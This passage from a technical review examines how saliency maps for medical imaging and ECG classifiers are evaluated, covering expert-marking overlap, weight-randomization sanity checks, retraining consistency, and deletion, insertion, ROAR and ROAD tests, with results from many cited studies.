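The self-consistency results are also ambiguous, because two networks that classify equally well may rely on different evidence, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps need not agree, but treat agreement as desirable. Their stricter comparison was with pairs of networks trained on the markings. Two U-Nets' outputs had a similarity of 0.976, far above that of any saliency method. However, a pneumothorax covers little of the film, so both outputs are mostly black and will match over most of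 their area. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, above the RetinaNets' 0.802.

#### The same criteria on bones

In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) applied the four criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand. Three specialist radiologists agreed on boxes around the abnormalities, which included fractures, arthritis and surgical hardware. The researchers compared six saliency methods with the performance of individual radiologists.

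| | Saliency methods, lowest to highest | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Localization (area under the precision-recall curve) | 0.438 to 0.590 | 0.816 |
| Self-consistency (intersection over union) | 0.427 to 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (intersection over union) | 0.250 to 0.502 | 0.613 |

Again no method met all four criteria, and XRAI again localized best. Scores were higher than for pneumothorax, but this does not show that the maps work better on bones, because boxes generally cover more of an image than a thin outlined rim and even noise would score higher against them. The main difference from the chest films is in the randomization test. Five of the six methods passed it, including XRAI and Integrated Gradients, which had failed it on both sets of chest films. Passing therefore depends on the network, the images and the pass mark as well as the method, so a vendor could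 not simply cite a published pass for its own product.

### Maps against radiologists

An average of old markings is a weak standard for a clinical tool, and a network trained on outlines has an advantage over a classifier trained without them. CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark for chest X-rays, added a comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, then independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two set the human standard.

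The developers tested seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They turned each map into an outline using Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates an image's bright pixels from its dark ones. They scored only films on which the finding was present, so maps for false alarms did not count. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, and the main results are for that combination.

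Averaged over the ten findings, the saliency method's overlap with the reference outlines was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). These percentages are relative to the radiologists' scores. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate.

The size and shape of the abnormality explained much of the variation. Overlap was higher for larger abnormalities and lower for those that were elongated or filled little of the rectangle around them. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would produce this pattern even with a perfect network. On a film about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid is about 143 pixels across. A square nodule half that width covers a quarter of one cell, so the intersection over union would be only 0.25 even if the map lit only the correct cell. The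 map's brightest point could fall on the nodule or beside it.

On two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), the maps overlapped significantly better with the reference than the radiologists' outlines did. For consolidation, the maps' score was 128.1% higher. This probably has more to do with the reference than with the maps, because the edges of such findings are hazy and radiologists use discretion in drawing them. Even for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists agreed best, their mean overlap was only 0.720. The maps' hit rate, which does not depend on where anyone draws the edge, was significantly worse than the radiologists' for seven findings and significantly better for none.

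The benchmark provides the least evidence on some very important findings. It had only 11 films with a pneumothorax, so even a method that hit all 11 could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 24% of cases.

### What the score says about the model

Poor overlap can come from the model, the attribution method, or both. The model may rely on the wrong feature, such as a chest drain, which a faithful map would then highlight, or the map may misrepresent a sound model. The CheXlocalize paper treats the second case as the most concerning, since a hospital might then reject a sound model. It concludes that its results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

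In their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, for example, the network was excellent at detecting whether a film contained a device, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.969. Yet the brightest point of the map fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. The network may have recognized the devices but Grad-CAM could not display thin, winding tubes, or the network may have recognized something else that very ill patients' films have in common. The overlap score would be the same in either case. Arun and colleagues mention similar evidence outside the experts' markings in their own data, such as low lung volumes and signs of a portable X-ray machine, which suggest that a patient is in hospital and so more likely to have pneumonia.

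Good overlap also does not show that a map is faithful. The average of the experts' markings scored 0.465 for pneumonia, higher than seven of the eight saliency methods, although it contains no information about any network. Arun and colleagues also computed maps from networks with random weights, which could not tell sick patients from healthy ones. For pneumonia, the SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients maps from the random network overlapped better with the experts' boxes than those from the trained network. For Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, there was no significant difference. The overlap in these four methods therefore cannot have come mainly from what the network had learned about pneumonia. Arun and colleagues suggest that methods which respond little to the weights are picking up details of the image, such as contrast and sharpness.

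Some recent papers still treat well-placed maps as proof that a model is sound. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion maps converged on the same anatomically meaningful regions, and concludes that the model had learned real signs of fracture rather than shortcuts. The agreement with occlusion shows that these regions affect the output, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. A cast or a metal plate lies over the broken bone, so if the network had learned to detect casts, all three methods could still highlight the right part of the arm, and hiding that part would lower the score. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) interprets the same kind of map more cautiously, noting that activation in a plausible place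 may come from normal anatomy or from artifacts correlated with the label, and that its localization cannot be measured without expert markings.

### Localization as the goal

A saliency map used only to point at a lesion does not need to be faithful to the model, so comparison with experts' markings is the right test. The hit rate suits this purpose better than overlap, because a reader who is looking at the right place can find the lesion's edges on her own. The hit rate needs to be reported along with the number of lesions that go unmarked when a film has several, and the results on films where the model raised a false alarm.

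Saliency maps used for this purpose must also be compared with tools built to localize. Arun and colleagues recommend detection or segmentation networks wherever localization is the aim, and their U-Net scored nearly twice as high as the best saliency method for pneumothorax. Such networks are expensive to train because radiologists must draw outlines or boxes on the training films, whereas a classifier needs only a label for each film. For pneumonia the difference was smaller, 0.596 against 0.519, and a developer with no markings to train on might reasonably accept it for a large, diffuse finding. The case for accepting a saliency map is much weaker for small nodules, where the maps in CheXlocalize fell furthest behind the radiologists. Even a developer who trains only on labels needs some markings to measure how often the map points to the wrong place.

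Newer networks can produce much better-placed maps, but the best figures come from models that were trained on outlines. Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, trained a network to label every pixel of a brain scan as background or one of three kinds of tumour tissue. They explained its output with Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several reference images. Across 47 test patients, 88.2% of the positive saliency fell inside the experts' tumour outlines, which covered 10.9% of the image. This is about eight times the share for an evenly spread map. The brightest pixel fell inside the outline on 97.6% of the slices analysed.

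These scores are not comparable with those of the chest-film classifiers. A network trained on tumour outlines has to use the tumour region, so a saliency map of its tumour output will naturally fall there. The network also outlines the tumour itself, so readers don't need the saliency map to find it. Hsu and Yu treat the scores as a check on internal consistency, not as evidence of clinical validity. They found that saliency tended to be more scattered in patients whose tumours the network outlined poorly, with a moderate correlation of 0.405.

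The Grad-CAM maps in the 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues showed that localization still varies widely between findings and hospitals for classifiers that learn only from labels. Even the maps' high hit rate for enlarged hearts is weaker evidence of accurate localization than it seems, because a fixed mark in the middle of the chest would probably have done well too.

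## Randomizing and retraining the model

The randomization test and the self-consistency test examine whether a map depends on what the network learned, which overlap with experts' markings cannot show. Both keep the image fixed and change only the network's weights. The randomization test replaces the trained weights with random ones, which destroys the network's ability to classify, so its map should change too. The self-consistency test retrains the network from a different random start, which produces a second network with about the same accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the two networks' maps should match.

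### The original test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces the randomization test by comparing saliency maps with the output of edge detectors, simple programs that mark sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector does not use a trained network, so its output cannot explain one. But given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the part of the image a viewer would expect a bird classifier to use, and its output closely resembles the maps of some popular attribution methods.

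The researchers start with the trained network's saliency map for an image. They then randomize the layer nearest the output, compute a new map for the same image, and measure how similar it is to the original. They randomize the next layer as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues did this with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and with smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

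Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomized, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random.

The bird was still recognizable in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. A bright pixel with the value 200 gets a larger score, ignoring the sign, than a dark pixel with the value 2 unless the gradient at the dark pixel is at least 100 times as large. However, randomization scrambled which scores were positive and which were negative. The researchers compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as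 they randomized the top layers, but when they ignored the signs, the maps still resembled the originals. A heatmap that displays only the size of the scores can therefore look convincing even if the network's layers have been randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues also retrained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after such training, it could not have explained the relation between the scan and the diagnosis. In their experiments, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes.

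Both tests can be run without expert markings, but they require access to the network's weights or its training data. A hospital that buys a closed product would have to rely on the vendor to run them.

### Objections to the test

Later critics accept that a saliency map should depend on the network's weights, but they dispute whether the amount the map changes when the weights are randomized measures the quality of the method.

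One problem is the measure of similarity. Many studies use the structural similarity index, which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a patch, $v$ its variance, $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is small. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that no map can be expected to score lower than pure noise unless the two maps being compared tend to be opposites. A random-number generator that used neither the film nor the network would therefore pass the test easily, while an edge detector, which also doesn't use the network, would fail it. Gradients in deep networks behave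 much like noise, so gradient maps have an advantage on this test that is unrelated to their faithfulness.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with another measure of faithfulness. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions that each map scored highest and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three. The two tests therefore cannot both be ranking methods by faithfulness. The researchers acknowledge that blurring is also an imperfect standard, because it makes images unnatural.

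The order of randomization is another problem. Starting at the output leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both enter a unit with random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

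$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10)\approx 0.03$$

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer in a 34-layer network of this kind, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. The network had barely changed, so its saliency maps should not have changed much either.

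The argument about early layers no longer holds once those layers are random too. It can be used to defend a method whose maps change slowly, but not one whose maps persist after every layer is randomized, as those of Guided Backpropagation did in 2018.

The task may be another explanation for that result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object on its black background. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps would then look alike because each correctly shows what its network responded to.

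Yona and Greenfeld tested this with tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group of five. For an image of an espresso and a baboon, the Guided Backpropagation map marked only the espresso when the network was trained, but both objects when it was random. The method therefore passed the randomization test on this task, after failing it on ordinary photographs. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, so it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to the weights but not how reliably it does so. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

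Radiographs have the same problem. A random network's map might well cover the heart, which is large and central, so a method could fail the test on enlarged hearts but pass on small nodules. Dependence on the task could also explain why XRAI failed on chest X-rays but passed on X-rays of the arm and hand. Binder and colleagues report that *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change.

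Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They also endorse earlier advice to keep the signs of the scores, and either to randomize layers starting from the input or to compare maps only after randomizing every layer.

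Their first version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the advantage of noisy methods. For both the original and the randomized network, it adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 maps, then compares the two averages. On ImageNet photographs, the similarity scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, which means they did worse than before, while the score of Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that this averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

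The other version, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into $B$ bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and measures the map's complexity by its entropy:

$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

The test measures the relative rise in a map's entropy after complete randomization of the network. Randomization removes what the network learned, so its map should have less structure. For example, a map with 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33. If the randomized network's map has its pixels spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, a relative rise of about 3.3.

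This removes the loophole for random-number generators, because their output is equally complex before and after randomization, so the rise is zero. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved a map's red patch from the left lung to the right without changing its size or intensity, the rise would also be zero, even though the map had changed substantially.

Researchers still use the 2018 procedure, sometimes with more than one measure of similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of transformer and found that the maps from before and after randomization looked more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation.

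### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest medical study to combine these tests. It used 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Each recording was a single representative heartbeat in eight leads, which are views of the heart from different directions. The team trained a separate convolutional network for each of nine diagnoses, ten times from different random starts, which gave 90 models. The mean area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was above 0.95 for all nine diagnoses.

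The team used nearly all the recordings for training. Computing maps is slow, so they limited the test set to 1,351 recordings from 250 patients. They produced more than 1.5 million maps with 12 attribution methods and ran four experiments.

The first compared different methods on the same model and recording, using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relation. Gradient SHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which belong to a family of methods that compare the input with a reference, had a correlation of 0.96. But DeepLiftSHAP correlated at only 0.34 with some other methods in that family, and correlations between families were low throughout. Even Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from Guided Backpropagation, correlated with it at only 0.37.

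Arends and colleagues do not treat this disagreement as proof of error, because the methods measure different quantities. It is still a serious problem for a cardiologist, because one method's map might highlight the start of the heartbeat and another's the end, for the same patient and the same prediction. A vendor who showed her only one map would have chosen the method for her, and the researchers say there is no agreed way to decide which method suits a given task.

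The second experiment measured self-consistency. Most methods had a mean correlation between 0.41 and 0.65 across the ten training runs. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest mean, at 0.29 (standard deviation 0.28), and SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82 (standard deviation 0.12). Grad-CAM varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The averages differed little by diagnosis, ranging from 0.54 to 0.62.

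For the third, the team randomized one model, a detector of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), from the output layer towards the input. Every method's maps lost most of their resemblance to the originals within three steps, at the same rate as the model lost its accuracy. Most correlations then approached zero, but those of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when every layer was random. These failures differ from those of 2018, when the gradient passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

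In the last experiment, the team disturbed the data points that each method scored highest, 1% at a time, up to 30% of the recording. If the scores are right, the model's accuracy should fall quickly.

| Method that chose the data points | AUROC after disturbing 30% |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |
| Most other methods | 0.75 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 |

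An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, so the points SmoothGrad chose were essential to the models. The points Grad-CAM chose hardly mattered. This network repeatedly halves the time resolution, which may have left Grad-CAM too few positions to locate anything precisely.

SmoothGrad ranked first for self-consistency and for finding the data the models needed, but it failed the randomization test. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test but ranked last on the perturbed data. A vendor could make either method look best by reporting only one test, so a buyer needs the results of every test for the model being sold.

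Arends and colleagues interpret the remaining resemblance as a sign that SmoothGrad's maps do not depend fully on what the model learned. The resemblance may instead come from the input, similar to Yona and Greenfeld's point about digits. The waves of a heartbeat are the only prominent features on an otherwise flat line, so a random network may also respond most strongly to them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only one model.

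In either case, the resemblance makes SmoothGrad's high self-consistency less impressive. If its map for a trained network partly resembles its map for a random one, its maps for two trained networks will probably resemble each other for the same reason, whatever the networks have learned. An edge detector, which ignores the network entirely, would have a perfect self-consistency of 1. Researchers should therefore report how much a trained network's map resembles a random network's, along with how much the maps of retrained networks agree.

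### Whether retrained models should give the same map

Arends and colleagues argue that stable and reliable explanations should agree across training runs. They appeal to what Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should get the same map. The result for normal heart rhythm particularly concerned them because the mean correlation between runs was only 0.57, even though just a few parts of the recording should matter for such a simple task.

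The principle doesn't quite apply, though, because it covers only networks that give identical outputs for every possible input. Two networks with an AUROC above 0.95 can still differ on many inputs and for many reasons. For example, left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, widens the main spike of the heartbeat in several leads. One network might measure the spike in the first chest lead and another in the last. Both would be accurate, but faithful maps of them would have little in common. A method that gave both networks the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. Arends and colleagues accept that different random starts can lead to different but equally valid internal representations.

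Someone auditing a single model, or deciding whether to accept one of its predictions, can therefore tolerate disagreement with a retrained copy, because she needs to know what this network used. But the disagreement has to come from the networks and not from an erratic attribution method, and she can't tell which from the correlation alone. She could check by disturbing the region that the first network's map highlights and running both networks. If only the first network's output changes, the networks rely on different evidence. She also has to repeat the audit whenever the vendor retrains the model, because the new version may use something else.

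Disagreement between maps is more harmful when researchers use them to discover signs of disease. A sign should be a fact about patients, but a map that changes with the random start partly reflects chance in training. In the example of the widened spike, a researcher who trained one network would report the first chest lead, and another who trained a second network would report the last. Each would report a real sign but miss that it appears in both leads. If the disagreement came from the attribution method instead, both might report regions that contain no information. Training many networks and keeping only the regions that recur would reduce this risk, but it would not remove a shortcut that every network had learned from the same data.

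Maps can be more consistent when the evidence has only one possible location, since a network can hardly detect an object such as a button from any other part of the image. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, trained networks to detect foreign objects such as clips and buttons on chest films. Over repeated training runs, the brightest point of the maps from a method called NormGrad hit the target with a score of 0.863, and the researchers report that results changed very little between network designs. But two networks with the same average hit rate may hit and miss on different films, so a stable average does not guarantee that a particular patient's map would stay much the same after retraining.

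### A pass on photographs of cattle

In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) show that passing the randomization test can prove little. They took six networks already trained on general images, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small classifier on top of each to label photographs of cattle as healthy, foot-and-mouth disease or lumpy skin disease. The best combination reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for the three classes) of 0.906 on 985 photographs from other sources.

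Their version of the randomization test usefully adds measured references for a high and a low correlation. The high reference comes from comparing maps from two halves of the set of trained classifiers, and the low one from comparing maps of different animals with the same diagnosis. They mainly used Grad-CAM for three convolutional networks and gradient times activation for three transformers, but also tried LeGrad, another method for transformers.

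| Comparison | Correlation, lowest to highest network |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the trained classifiers | 0.950 to 0.983 |
| Main maps, random classifier | 0.025 to 0.191 |
| Main maps, last block of the network random | −0.070 to 0.105 |
| LeGrad, last block of the network random | 0.938 to 0.958 |

The main maps clearly passed the test, although it covered only 24 images for the classifier and 12 for the network beneath it. LeGrad's maps hardly changed after Valerio and Ticona randomized the last block, even though the predicted disease changed in 4 to 8 of the 12 images. The maps stopped resembling the originals only when more of the network was randomized. This gave Valerio and Ticona a good reason not to present LeGrad's maps as explanations.

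They then shrank each photograph to a 4 by 4 grid of coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister or lump. A simple classifier trained on these thumbnails still recognized 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases and had a balanced accuracy of 0.527, compared with 0.333 for chance. The photographs of foot-and-mouth disease were often close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands, while those of lumpy skin disease typically differed in composition and colour. A classifier could therefore solve much of the task from how people had taken the pictures.

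This does not prove that the six networks relied on composition, but if they did, the randomization test could not have detected it. Randomizing the weights destroys a network's ability to recognize gloved hands as well as blisters, so a map that highlighted the gloves would change and the method would pass. Valerio and Ticona call a pass "a weak guarantee" for this reason. A pass shows that the map depends on the trained model, but not that the model uses signs of disease or that the map falls on a lesion. No veterinary specialist had assessed the maps, so the study could not establish whether they fell on lesions.

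## Removing the highlighted regions

A map can pass the randomization test and still mark regions that have little effect on the network's output. Deletion and insertion tests measure that effect. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both tests in *RISE*, along with an attribution method of the same name. The method hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible. Unlike the randomization test, the deletion and insertion tests need only the network's inputs and outputs, so a hospital can run them on a closed product.

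### Computing the score

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the regions of the image by saliency.
2. Record the network's confidence in its prediction for the intact image.
3. Cover the highest-ranked regions with a filler, such as plain grey, and record the confidence again.
4. Continue down the ranking until the filler covers the whole image.
5. Plot the confidence against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

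If the map is faithful, the confidence falls early and the area is small. An invented film gives these confidences when the regions are removed in the map's order and in a random order:

| Share removed | Map's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One third | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Two thirds | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each strip under the curve is one third wide, and its height is the average of the confidences at its two ends. The areas are

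$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.9+0.4}{2}+\frac{0.4+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right)\approx 0.37$$

for the map and

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.9+0.7}{2}+\frac{0.7+0.4}{2}+\frac{0.4+0.1}{2}\right)\approx 0.53$$

for the random order. The first number means little without the second, because some networks lose confidence quickly whatever is covered. On images of semiconductor wafers, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a deletion score of 0.544 for the maps of one convolutional network and 0.508 for a random order, so the maps did slightly worse than chance. For a small transformer explained by attention rollout, the scores were 0.221 and 0.480. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a test similar to insertion on brain scans and chest X-rays, and there too random masks sometimes beat established methods.

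The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a large area under the confidence curve is good. The two tests can disagree when evidence is redundant. Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid at the base of both lungs, and either side alone is enough for the network to detect it. A map that highlights only the left side will do badly on deletion, because the right side keeps the network's confidence high, but well on insertion, because the left side alone restores that confidence.

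Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted regions with grey and started the insertion test from a blurred image. Regions restored to a plain canvas have sharp edges that can form a misleading shape; their example is an oval that the network classifies as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but it removes too little information for the deletion test, since a good network can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

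Neither test checks whether the evidence makes medical sense. On the imagined pneumothorax film, the network relied on the chest drain, so a map highlighting the drain would get an excellent deletion score.

### What the network does with a blanked image

The main flaw of both tests is that an image with blanked patches is unlike anything the network was trained on. Its confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first network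 failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

Convolutional networks may even classify an image by the pattern of the blacked-out patches. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and the network called it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they chose. They then blacked out the top-scoring regions of four LIME explanations: the network's own, one from a retrained copy, one from a different type of network, and a random one. All four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On a chest X-ray, where a pneumothorax appears as a dark area, a black patch at the edge of the lung might even raise the pneumothorax score it is supposed to lower.

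The choice of filler also affects how attribution methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), by Picard, Boissin and colleagues, shows this for the deletion scores of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and proves that it happens even for linear models. The two investments from the first section, a large holding with a low return and a small one with a high return, show why. If the test sets a holding to zero, the large one matters more, and gradient times input ranks them correctly. If the test takes one dollar from a holding, the small one matters more, and the plain gradient ranks them correctly. A vendor could therefore pick the filler that favors its own method.

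Insertion rankings changed less when the filler changed, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from anything in the training data, which is a reason to distrust those rankings. For deletion, 80% of the score accumulated while the images were still fairly normal. None of the existing fillers they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

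### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the removed pixels held the important information, even a network trained on such images will do badly.

Retraining the model after removing features was tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The ranking deliberately put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone. When the test with retraining was run on three collections of photographs, rankings from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no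 better than a random order. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

ROAR requires a great deal of computation. The study compared 18 rankings at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five training runs each, for a total of 1,350 networks. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and note that redundant features can hide the effect of a removal. In the pneumothorax example, a faithful map highlights the drain. After the drains are removed from all the films, a new network can learn to detect the rim of air instead, and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR would then give the map a poor score even though it showed exactly what the original network used.

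The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the outlines of the removed pixels. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one saliency method's outlines, compared with 85% for the full images. A retrained network can therefore identify the class from the shape of the removed area. When it does, accuracy doesn't drop, and a good map looks bad.

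### Noisy interpolation

To make the holes harder to detect, Rong and colleagues fill them from the surrounding pixels, a procedure they call ROAD, for "remove and debias". Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x = \frac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \frac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the pixel gets $80 + 20 = 100$. Where removed pixels touch, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so a network cannot recognize the filled pixels by their smoothness.

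A sound test should rank attribution methods similarly whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first. With a fixed filler and retraining, the correlation between these two rankings was −0.01, and with interpolation it was 0.61. Interpolation also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

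Although interpolation is fast, it may not remove the evidence. It would erase a small nodule surrounded by normal lung, but it could partly rebuild a large hazy area from any haze left at the edges.

ROAR and ROAD also share a bias towards blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring the maps of several methods improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The blur used only the finished maps, so it could not have added information about the network. Pixels removed according to a blurred map form solid blocks, which take away more of an object than the same number of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when the same area was removed as a random rectangle. A smooth map can therefore beat scattered random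 pixels without being faithful, and a fairer control would remove random blocks of similar size.

### Attention masking

Transformers allow cleaner removal because researchers can drop a region's tokens, or block other tokens from attending to them, without putting anything in their place. Jain and colleagues found that transformers tested this way usually kept their predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. This method also made the four LIME explanations easy to tell apart. Removing the regions in the transformer's own explanation changed its predictions fastest, while removing random regions changed few of them.

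Attention masking takes little compute, but it doesn't work for convolutional networks, whose filters need a complete grid of pixels. It also removes whole patches, so if a patch contains both a thin rim of air and the lung beside it, masking can't show which one the network used.

Jain and colleagues got a similar benefit for a convolutional network by training it on images with half the patches blacked out at random. The vendor would have to do this before selling the product, or the test would again be of a different network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs. They report that the correction consistently reduced the distortion on medical images, text and tables, and that it matched or outperformed more demanding remedies. The results then apply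 to the corrected outputs, which differ slightly from what the clinician sees unless the product also uses the correction.

### Breast MRI with four kinds of removal

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices matter for a medical model. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing 5% at a time with black patches, white patches, patches at the scan's lowest brightness, or attention masking. The table gives the areas for a random order and for three of the attribution methods. Lower values are better.

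| | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

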